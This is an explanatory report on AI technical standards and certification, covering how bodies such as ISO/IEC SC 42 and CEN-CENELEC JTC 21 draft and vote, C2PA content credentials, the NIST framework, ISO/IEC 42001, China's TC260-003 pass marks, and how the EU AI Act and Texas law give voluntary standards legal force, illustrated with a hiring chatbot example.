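# Technical standards and certification as instruments of AI risk governance

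## What technical standards are, who writes them and how compliance is checked

Technical standards are published documents that set out agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Certification is a written statement by an independent party that a product or organisation meets them. Industry has long relied on both for products such as electrical goods and medical devices, and over the past decade standards bodies have begun to write standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments and companies now use them to manage AI risks such as unfair hiring software or forged news pictures. The best-known are the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency; ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages AI; and the European standards meant to support the EU's AI Act.

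### Standards, laws, frameworks and codes

The European Union's 2012 law on standardisation defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous use, and "with which compliance is not compulsory". *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from Croatia's standards body, HZN, adds that a standard must be established by consensus. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also separates standards from law. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, explains that governments impose technical regulations, which are mandatory, while standards are voluntary. A firm that ignores a standard breaks no rule unless a law or a contract makes that standard binding.

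The NIST framework is also voluntary, but a government agency wrote it. NIST asked for public comments and then settled the text itself, without a ballot of national bodies. An industry code needs even less procedure. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies, published a code on synthetic media in 2023, with OpenAI and TikTok among the first supporters. The code commits only the organisations that sign up to it.

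### The kinds of standard

Standards differ in what they fix, and a buyer who misses the difference can read far too much into a claim of compliance.

A vocabulary standard defines terms. The vocabulary standard for AI is ISO/IEC 22989. NorwAI's *ISO/IEC standardization of AI* describes it as a source of common concepts and terms for people who write other standards or need to understand one another.

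A test method specifies how to measure something. Two laboratories that follow the same method should get comparable results, but whether a result is good enough is a separate decision. For example, the ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks, which is how well a network performs when its inputs or conditions change. One part uses formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about the network's behaviour, and another uses statistics.

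Process standards specify the steps an organisation must take, but following them all does not guarantee a good product. Examples are ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 5338, which covers the life cycle of AI systems.

Threshold standards, which set a result that the product must reach, are rare in AI. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued one of the clearest examples in February 2024, a set of security requirements for generative AI services. Assessors put a sample of test questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, followed in 2025.

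An interoperability standard lets products from different makers work together. The main AI-related example comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its specification describes a signed record of where a file came from, known publicly as Content Credentials. One company's camera can write the record and another company's website can read it.

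### How a signed record of origin works

The record, or manifest, has three components, as C2PA (2025) sets out: assertions, a claim and a signature. The process runs as follows.

- A camera, an editing program or an image generator writes down assertions about the file, for example that it created or edited the image, and whether AI did the work.
- The tool computes a cryptographic hash of the content. This is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content, however slightly. The tool stores the hash as one more assertion, which C2PA calls the hard binding.
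- The tool gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key. A certificate authority has vouched for that key, much as it does for a secure website.
- The tool usually embeds the manifest in the file, which then travels with its own record.

Anyone with suitable software can check the result. The software recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one, tests the signature with the matching public key, and looks for the signer's certificate authority on C2PA's trust list. The hashes differ if someone has changed the picture since the signing, and the signature check fails if someone has rewritten the record.

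These checks show who made a claim about the file and that nobody has altered the claim or the file since, but they do not show that the claim is true. A photographer can stage a scene and shoot it with a conforming camera, and the record will pass every check. C2PA itself says that Content Credentials verify only whether provenance data is well formed, untampered and signed by someone on a known list.

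The signature on the manifest belongs to the tool, not the publisher. According to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, a publisher who wants to vouch for a picture has to add a separate identity assertion, signed with a second certificate. The manifest's history may also have gaps. If someone crops a photo in a program that does not support the standard and then brings it back into one that does, the new signer implicitly vouches for the crop.

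Records also go missing, because many websites strip such data from files and anyone can remove it on purpose. C2PA's remedy is a "soft binding", an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that leads back to a stored copy of the manifest, though IPTC warns that these techniques produce both false matches and misses. IPTC hopes that the absence of a record will one day be enough to signal that content might not be trustworthy. C2PA warns in its explainer against assuming anything from absence alone, since adding a record is optional. For now, C2PA's view is the better one because most genuine pictures carry no credentials.

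C2PA is not a standards body under the EU definition, but ISO has circulated a version of its specification as a draft international standard, ISO 22144. ASIS&T, a professional society for information science, found the technical details fine but voted against the draft because several of the other standards cited in it looked out of date (*ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*).

### Who writes standards and who votes

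ISO and IEC, two international federations of national standards bodies, write their AI standards in SC 42, a joint committee they set up in 2017. The American standards body, ANSI, runs its secretariat, and according to ISO its American chair, Wael Diab, serves until the end of 2027. The parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), listed convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China for SC 42's five main working groups.

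A project begins when a simple majority of the committee's participating countries approve it and at least five name experts to work on it. According to ISO, these experts act in a personal capacity, not as national delegates. Countries take over at the next stage, when the chair judges whether the participating members have reached consensus. The 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Opponents have a right to be heard but no veto. The committee's leadership decides case by case which interests count as concerned, which gives a few officers considerable discretion.

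A draft standard passes a ballot if at least two thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating members and 10 other national bodies vote, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favour from the participating members, and it fails if 11 or more of the 40 votes are against. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes without technical comments. Bodies such as the OECD, Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation cannot vote, but they may comment, and the committee must treat their comments like those of a national body.

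The European counterpart of SC 42 is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC with a Danish secretariat. CEN and CENELEC say its tasks are to adopt suitable international standards, including those of SC 42, and to write European ones where EU law and values call for them. National bodies vote in JTC 21 too, and larger countries' votes carry more weight. *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) contrasts this national representation with direct participation at ETSI, the European telecommunications body, where companies can themselves be members. The *Technical Standardization Data Sheet Trustworthy AI* (2025), from Luxembourg's standards body ILNAS, lists 39 published standards and 46 projects for SC 42 in November 2025, 15 and 27 for JTC 21, and 17 and 10 for ETSI's committee on securing AI. Luxembourg had 23 delegates to follow the work of both SC 42 and JTC 21.

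Other bodies give the vote to different people. At IEEE, the international engineers' association, individuals or companies join a balloting group for each standard. Three quarters of the group must return a ballot, and three quarters of those voting yes or no must approve. Companies can join the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and help draft its recommendations, but governments decide on texts with regulatory consequences. TC260 works under China's national standards administration and draws its members from ministries, research institutes and companies, so the state takes part in drafting from the start.

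National programmes mostly produce maps and advice for the people who write standards. Germany's standards bodies DIN and DKE published an AI roadmap in 2020 and a second edition in 2022 that listed 116 standardisation needs. CEN and CENELEC cite the German roadmap among the documents whose recommendations led them to found JTC 21. Canada's standards council runs a collaborative on AI and data governance in which officials, companies and civil society identify gaps and recommend work. The UK's AI Standards Hub opened in 2022 under the Alan Turing Institute, with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, and offers a searchable database of standards along with training and research.

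### How compliance is checked

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that requirements are met. The maker can assess its own product and declare the result, which is cheap and fast but requires the buyer to trust the maker. A customer can audit a supplier or test a product before signing a contract, which works for a bank or ministry that has the staff but hardly works for a small firm. An independent party can also carry out the assessment and issue a certificate.

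Accreditation bodies examine the competence and impartiality of certifiers. There is usually one per country, such as UKAS in Britain or DAkkS in Germany. The certifier audits the company, and the company shows its certificate to customers. AI auditing needed its own rules, so in 2022 SC 42 agreed to ballot a project on requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO and IEC published the result in 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers can also work without accreditation, and their audits may be just as thorough, but no official body has checked whether they are.

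C2PA runs its own, smaller system for checking compliance, so the group that wrote the specification also decides which products conform to it. C2PA states that a maker must put its product through an evaluation and sign a legal agreement to obtain a signing certificate and a place on the public list of conforming products. The certificate authority examines the product's design and its security at the time, and records a security level in the certificate.

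### The example of a hiring chatbot

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that screens job applicants, and in a trial it passes 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, so the women's pass rate is 0.7 times the men's. A vocabulary standard helps the seller and the employer mean the same thing by "AI system" and "bias" in their contract. A test method lets them agree on how to count, for instance how large the sample must be and what counts as a pass.

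Deciding whether a ratio of 0.7 is acceptable requires a threshold. US federal guidelines of 1978 treat a ratio below four fifths as a sign of possible discrimination, and the chatbot would fall below that level. But government agencies wrote those guidelines, so they are not a standard in the sense used here, and the ratio does not decide a court case by itself. A process standard would require the seller to look for such gaps, record them and assign someone to deal with them. A seller who did all this could comply even if the ratio stayed at 0.7. ISO/IEC TS 12791 describes techniques the seller could try for treating unwanted bias in machine learning. Anti-discrimination law applies whichever standards the seller follows.

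How compliance was checked matters as much. The seller may have run the trial itself, the employer may have repeated it on its own applicants, or a certifier may have done the check. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the seller manages AI, so the employer cannot infer from it that anyone measured this chatbot's pass rates.

### What a buyer learns from a test, a certificate, a label or a report

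Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a testing framework with software that companies use to test their own AI systems. It combines technical tests of properties such as fairness and robustness with a checklist of processes. Buyers get a structured report that includes measurements, but the company chooses the test data and the framework sets no pass mark. More than 60 organisations had joined the foundation behind AI Verify when it opened in 2023, though this figure does not show how many systems had been tested.

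IEEE offers an ethics certificate, CertifAIEd, alongside its 7000 series of standards. In that series, IEEE 7000 sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns during design, and IEEE 7001 covers transparency. For CertifAIEd, assessors examine a system against criteria for accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. The City of Vienna was an early holder. The certificate shows a buyer that outsiders examined a particular system, but by itself it gives little idea of how close the decision to certify was.

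Labels condense the results of an assessment even further. Denmark's D-seal, launched in 2021, recognises a company's IT security and responsible use of data, and covers AI only as part of this. In 2022 the German engineering association VDE published a specification for a label that, like an energy label, grades a product. It gives an AI product separate grades for qualities such as transparency, fairness and reliability. Malta announced a voluntary certification scheme for AI systems in 2019, in which independent auditors were to review the technology. VDE's design is the most useful of these for comparing products, because separate grades show when a reliable system is opaque, while a single mark could obscure this.

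A buyer with time to read will learn most from an audit report. In 2021, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published its AIC4 catalogue, which sets criteria for cloud AI services in areas such as robustness, data quality and bias. In the report, an independent auditor describes the service and the tests, and lists any deviations. The fuller type of report also covers whether the controls worked over several months. The buyer must still decide whether the results suit the intended use, which takes some expertise.

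C2PA's uptake is the easiest to see because anyone can inspect a signed file. IPTC reports that by July 2026 the coalition had over 400 members besides its steering committee, and OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft were embedding credentials in their AI-generated content. TikTok reads these credentials to label AI-made uploads. LinkedIn shows a small icon on signed images but strips the credentials from the copy it displays, so readers cannot check that copy independently. Some credentials have already lapsed. After a user showed that Nikon cameras could sign fraudulent images, the company said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. C2PA has also replaced its interim trust list with a stricter one, and file-checking software no longer has to accept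 signatures that rely on the old list.

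## What AI risk-management standards require

Most AI risk-management standards specify the steps a company should take and the records it should keep, but leave the company to decide how much risk is too much. The NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft European standard on risk management all work this way. China's standard for generative AI is the main exception.

### The NIST framework

The US Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, after a request for information, three workshops and two public drafts. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* describes it as usable in any sector. The first part discusses what makes an AI system trustworthy, including safety, security, privacy, transparency and fairness. The second part, known as the Core, divides the work into four functions:

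- Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture across the whole organisation.
- Map establishes what a system is for, who will use it and whom it might harm.
- Measure covers the tests and other methods for assessing those risks.
- Manage covers the decisions that follow, such as which risks to treat first and whether to release the system.

The functions break down into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, most of them a sentence long. Under subcategory Measure 2.11, for example, an organisation evaluates the fairness and bias issues it identified under Map and documents the results.

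The hiring chatbot described earlier passed 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women. Under Map, its seller would note that the product affects people's access to work and that women might fare worse. Under Measure 2.11, the seller would run the trial and produce a test report as evidence, giving the sample, the pass rate for each sex and the ratio of 0.7. Under Manage 1.1, it would then decide whether the chatbot achieves its purposes and whether deployment should go ahead. NIST does not prescribe a tolerance for the ratio, so the seller applies its own, and either releasing or withdrawing the chatbot can fit the framework. NIST does not certify that anyone has followed the framework.

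According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency released the framework's companion Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. The profile covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. Several concern what a model produces: confabulation (confident false statements), violent or hateful content, obscene or abusive content, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The profile also covers data privacy, information security, intellectual property, harmful bias, environmental impacts and "information integrity", which includes the spread of false material. The last two risks are "human-AI configuration", such as people relying too heavily on a chatbot, and weaknesses in components from other suppliers. The profile proposes more than 200 actions to address these risks, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026).

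NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This could affect substance as well as wording, because one of the six Govern categories deals with workforce diversity and Measure 2.12 covers environmental impact. If NIST applies the instruction to the profile too, at least two of its 12 risks would need rewriting.

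NIST's pages describe the revision as in progress and still offer version 1.0. In April 2026 the agency released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure. Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST updated its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) the next day. The page has the new title but still lists the framework under its old name.

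### ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, applies ISO's general risk-management guide, ISO 31000, to AI. Under ISO 31000, an organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies, analyses and evaluates its risks, treats those that need it, and keeps the results under review. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps this sequence and adds AI-specific material, such as a catalogue of risk sources and a guide to which steps belong at each stage of a system's life. Both documents are guidance and contain no requirements, so auditors cannot certify an organisation against them.

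ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out its requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same structure as the standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). A company must work out its context and who has a stake in its AI (clause 4). Top management must issue an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5), and the company must plan how it will assess and treat risks (6). It must then provide staff, training and documents (7), carry out the plans (8), monitor the results and audit itself (9), and correct any problems (10).

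Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. They include checks on data quality and origin, event logs, a channel through which staff can report concerns, and a clear division of responsibilities with suppliers. The company first decides which controls it needs to address its risks, then compares its list with Annex A to see whether it has missed any. It records the outcome in a "statement of applicability", with a reason for including or leaving out each control. A company that only buys AI systems might leave out several development controls. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls, so a customer should ask for the statement as well as the certificate.

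The company must also assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on this impact assessment. An assessor describes the system, its data and its intended and foreseeable uses, then identifies the people affected and the likely benefits and harms. For the hiring chatbot, the people affected would include applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

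### The audit cycle and the market for certificates

A certification audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the documents and judges whether the company is ready, and then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the management system works as described. The auditor does not normally test the AI models. A serious failure, known as a major nonconformity, holds up the certificate until the company corrects it. The certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year, after which the company needs another full audit.

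Each certificate covers only what is within its scope. In November 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced certification for its Amazon Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe services. Customers of other AWS services could not have relied on that original certificate. AWS passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings.

ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for certifiers. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and adds requirements on the competence and rigour needed to audit AI (ISO, 2025). It was published only in July 2025, so certifiers issued the earliest certificates, including the one to AWS, under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone.

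Accreditation is also recent in several countries. The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced in November 2025 that it was the first certifier with British accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 (BSI, 2025). It already had Dutch accreditation, and it reported an American one in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). Canada's standards council accredited its first certifier, MHM Advisory, in 2025, according to *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness* (Sartoretto, 2025).

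There is no dependable worldwide count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of ISO's annual count, gives totals for 16 management standards, but not for ISO/IEC 42001. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* describes the next edition, which counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025 and so omits any issued since. Figures from CertSearch, the international database of certificates, may also be too low, because Germany's accreditation body, DAkkS, does not require certifiers to use it. DAkkS's *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* warns that voluntarily publishing certificate data there may breach accreditation law.

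### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. In product safety, risk means the probability that someone will be harmed, combined with the severity of that harm. A company can act differently depending on which definition it uses.

Suppose the seller of the hiring chatbot worries about lawsuits because the chatbot rejects qualified women. It could buy insurance, or write a contract that passes liability to the employer. Either step reduces the risk to the seller's objectives but does not help the women. Under the product-safety definition, the risk falls only when fewer qualified women lose the chance of a job. ISO/IEC 42001 does require an impact assessment that covers these women, but the company weighs the results within a system built around its own policy and objectives.

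An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove that a company meets Article 17 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. The European Commission assessed the international standard and found it unsuitable for this purpose, as it told the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the Commission oversees AI standards. It found "foundational differences" in how the two texts understand risk and in what their management systems are for. A certified company can still reuse much of its paperwork, such as its internal audits and records of responsibilities.

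### A worked example from the draft European standard

JTC 21 has written a separate risk-management standard, prEN 18228, which CEN and CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks to organisations. The standard is still a draft, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists it as a project, with a German and English version dated October.

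With invented figures, the process might run like this for the hiring chatbot:

- The seller identifies a hazard. The training data contain few people who returned to work after a long break, and the model gives such people low scores.
- It then writes a risk scenario. A qualified woman who spent two years caring for a child applies, the chatbot scores her below the cut-off, and the employer never sees her application.
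- To estimate the probability, the seller tests 1,000 applications from qualified people with career breaks. The chatbot wrongly rejects 80 of them, or 8%. The seller rates the severity as high because the harm affects people's livelihoods and they may never discover it.
- The seller chooses controls. The AI Act puts changes to the design first, then protective measures, then information and training for users. The seller retrains the model without employment dates and has a recruiter review borderline rejections.
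- A second test finds 40 wrong rejections in 1,000. This 4% is the residual risk, which the seller must evaluate along with whatever remains from other hazards.

The seller must set the criteria that determine whether 4% is acceptable. The draft requires these criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose one seller sets a limit of 5% and a competitor with an identical product sets 2%. The first may release its chatbot, but the second must improve its product first. If 10,000 qualified people with career breaks apply through each product in a year, the first product wrongly rejects about 400 and the second, once it meets its limit, no more than 200. Both sellers can comply with the draft if they justify their limits and follow the process.

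Providers are not completely free to choose these criteria. The draft standard includes an annex on the evidence behind them, and providers must take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". CEN-CENELEC define this as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. An authority might still decide that 5% breaches the AI Act, but the standard contains no figure to support its case.

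Leaving out a numerical limit on acceptable risk is reasonable because the same standard has to cover exam grading, border control and hiring. The wording on acceptable risk also closely follows ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, which has worked this way for years. But makers of medical devices also have product standards with fixed limits, for example on how much electric current may leak from a machine, while sellers of hiring software have no equivalent. The European Commission will review the final text against a checklist under which a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and limits that each provider sets for itself are hard to reconcile with that criterion.

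### China's numerical pass marks

China's requirements of February 2024, known as TC260-003, set minimum samples and limits for training data besides the pass marks mentioned earlier.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
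| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

A model passes if it gives no more than 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions. This limit is the same for every provider, whereas the European draft would let providers choose their own. But each provider writes its own bank of test questions and may carry out the assessment itself, so it has some influence over how hard the test is.

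The numbers also depend on what the standard counts as acceptable. TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. Some, such as discrimination by sex or religion and breaches of privacy, would be familiar anywhere. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert state power. A fixed pass mark makes compliance easier to check, but a model can meet the one in TC260-003 by censoring political speech.

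TC260-003 was a technical document from the committee and did not rank as a national standard. Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, which is formally voluntary. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities for services open to the public that could influence public opinion. Under TC260-003, a provider making such a filing was to assess its service against the document and submit the report, so a company that wanted to launch a public chatbot had little practical choice but to use it.

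### Evidence that management standards change outcomes

No study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification reduces harm from AI, and the first certificates are only about two years old. The best evidence comes from older standards with the same structure.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 California companies, comparing those that adopted the ISO 9001 quality management standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching makes the comparison fairer, but well-run companies may still have been more likely to seek certification.

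The results for environmental management are more encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, found that ISO 14001 certification improved US facilities' compliance with government regulations. They studied more than 3,700 facilities and used a statistical model to account for the fact that certified facilities had chosen to join. These facilities were already subject to legal limits and inspections, which most AI systems are not, so the finding is a weak guide to what ISO/IEC 42001 will achieve. Researchers studying ISO/IEC 27001 have looked mostly at company finances and seldom at security breaches.

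The strongest experiment concerns auditors rather than a management standard. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers randomly selected a group from 473 plants, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution.

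Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate choose and pay their certifier. Accreditation bodies review certifiers' files and watch some of their audits, but they do not routinely send a second team to repeat an audit.

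## How voluntary standards gain legal force, and who decides their content

Some laws reward companies for following a voluntary document. The EU's AI Act presumes that providers of high-risk AI systems comply with the requirements covered by certain European standards if they follow those standards. In the United States, Texas and Colorado have written the NIST framework into legal defences. Neither approach makes the document compulsory, but both give the people who write it some influence over what the law demands in practice.

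### From a legal requirement to a presumption

The AI Act states its requirements broadly. Article 15, for example, requires providers to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Harmonised standards are meant to turn such phrases into instructions that engineers can follow. Once the European Commission has cited a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Commission says public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. Providers may choose another method, but they must show that it satisfies the Act.

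The process begins with a request from the Commission. The Commission sent its first request for the AI Act (M/593 in CEN and CENELEC's numbering) in May 2023, a year before EU lawmakers adopted the Act, and replaced it in June 2025 with one that matches the final text (M/613). The request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

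Experts in JTC 21 then write the drafts. European Commission officials attend as observers to explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote. Seven officials were registered as observers when the Commission replied to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, five of them from the unit that supervises the Act's implementation.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry. National standards bodies vote and comment, and anyone else with an interest may comment too. The experts normally revise the text before the national bodies hold a final vote.

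The Commission then compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. It held a trial assessment in February 2025, in which about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. If the Commission is satisfied with a finished standard, it cites the standard in the Official Journal and the presumption begins.

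### The first cited standard, EN 18286

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete this process. Its enquiry began in late 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. That was nearly three and a half years after the original request.

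The standard supports Article 17, which lists what a provider's quality management system must include, such as procedures for testing, data management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The Commission asked for a new standard because it had judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable.

EN 18286 can require a provider to have a procedure for testing accuracy, but following it creates no presumption that the system is accurate enough, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The Act's requirements on risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity are in other articles, each of which needs its own standard. An annex to each harmonised standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements, so a provider can see which requirements the presumption covers.

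Suppose an authority inspects the seller of the hiring chatbot in 2028. If the seller follows EN 18286, the authority must presume that the seller's quality management meets Article 17 unless it can show otherwise. But if the authority asks why women pass at only 0.7 times the men's rate, the seller cannot cite EN 18286 as an answer.

The Commission's review checklist says that requirements should concern the design and properties of a product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This criterion fits the quality management standard badly, because that standard is mostly about the company. The Commission had little choice here, since Article 17 itself regulates how providers organise their work. But the checklist was written for standards on physical products, and more AI standards will fit it badly.

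### Late standards and a later law

The other standards are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated on 21 October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. At the time of the update, EN 18286 was the only standard cited, and the rest were still in development. Nine of the ten areas in the request, including risk management, therefore had no standard that could support a presumption of conformity.

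In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a small drafting group, chosen from experts already active in JTC 21, that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, the two bodies could skip the final vote and leave any comments for the next version.

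This saves time but somewhat weakens consensus. Experts outside the drafting group see the text only when others have largely settled it. If they find a mistake during the enquiry, the correction may have to wait for a second edition, even though the Commission could already have cited the first. CEN-CENELEC reply that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders. That protects the right to comment, but comments are less useful if nobody has to address them before publication. The measure may not have affected EN 18286, since a catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records the close of a formal approval vote on 11 June 2026.

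Article 41 of the Act also allows the Commission to write the rules itself if the standards bodies' work is late or inadequate. These "common specifications" carry the same presumption. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to adopt them at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance is quicker to produce but gives providers no presumption.

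EU lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. The Commission's first proposal for the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, tied the start date to a Commission decision that adequate standards or other support were available. The duties would apply six months after that decision to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and twelve months after it to AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices. If no decision came, they would apply on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

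The adopted law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), keeps those two final dates but drops the link to the standards. It delays the duties for listed uses by 16 months from the original date of 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products by 12 months from 2 August 2027. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses would have begun.

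If the Commission had found the standards adequate on 1 February 2027, the proposal would have required the seller of the hiring chatbot to comply from August 2027. The adopted text gives the seller until December 2027 regardless of when the standards are ready. The fixed date is better for planning, and it stops the pace of a private committee from determining when the law applies. But job applicants cannot get the law's protection before December, even if the standards are ready sooner, and providers must comply then even if the standards are unfinished.

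Some products will be exempt for longer, because the duties do not generally apply to a type of system that was already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council state that one unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A seller who launches the chatbot in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged. Retraining the model might count as a significant change, so the exemption will probably be less useful for software that needs regular updates than for a machine.

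The Omnibus also calls on the Commission to request that the standards bodies write further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These are to build on the AI Act standards, most of which are not yet final.

### When providers may assess themselves

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market. For most uses listed in Annex III, the provider does this alone.

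| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires |

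The seller of the hiring chatbot would check its own quality management system and technical documents against the Act, sign a declaration and add the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU rules. No outsider has to review the chatbot first. An authority can investigate later, but by then the chatbot may have rejected thousands of applicants.

The lack of standards matters most for biometrics. A company that sells facial recognition can assess itself only if it applies the relevant standards or common specifications in full. If neither exists in December 2027, every such company will need a notified body to do the assessment.

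The Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer can still rely on harmonised standards instead of an assessment by a notified body when a product contains high-risk AI, if the law on that product allows it.

Member states designate notified bodies, and the Commission lists them in its public NANDO database. The Omnibus cites delays in setting up national assessment arrangements as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It also lets bodies already approved under certain product laws assess high-risk AI in those products, under conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. These bodies will need a designation under the AI Act by the time that permission ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for AI in products begin. A body that tests heart monitors, for example, must show that it can also assess the machine learning inside them. The Omnibus therefore introduces codes that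 specify which types of AI each body is competent to assess.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

American states have relied on existing frameworks instead of commissioning new ones. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for AI risk.

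Following NIST is therefore not enough, since the company must also have found the problem. The defence may matter less than it seems for a product like the hiring chatbot. The Texas act states that a disparate impact does not by itself prove intent, so a pass ratio of 0.7 would not establish a violation.

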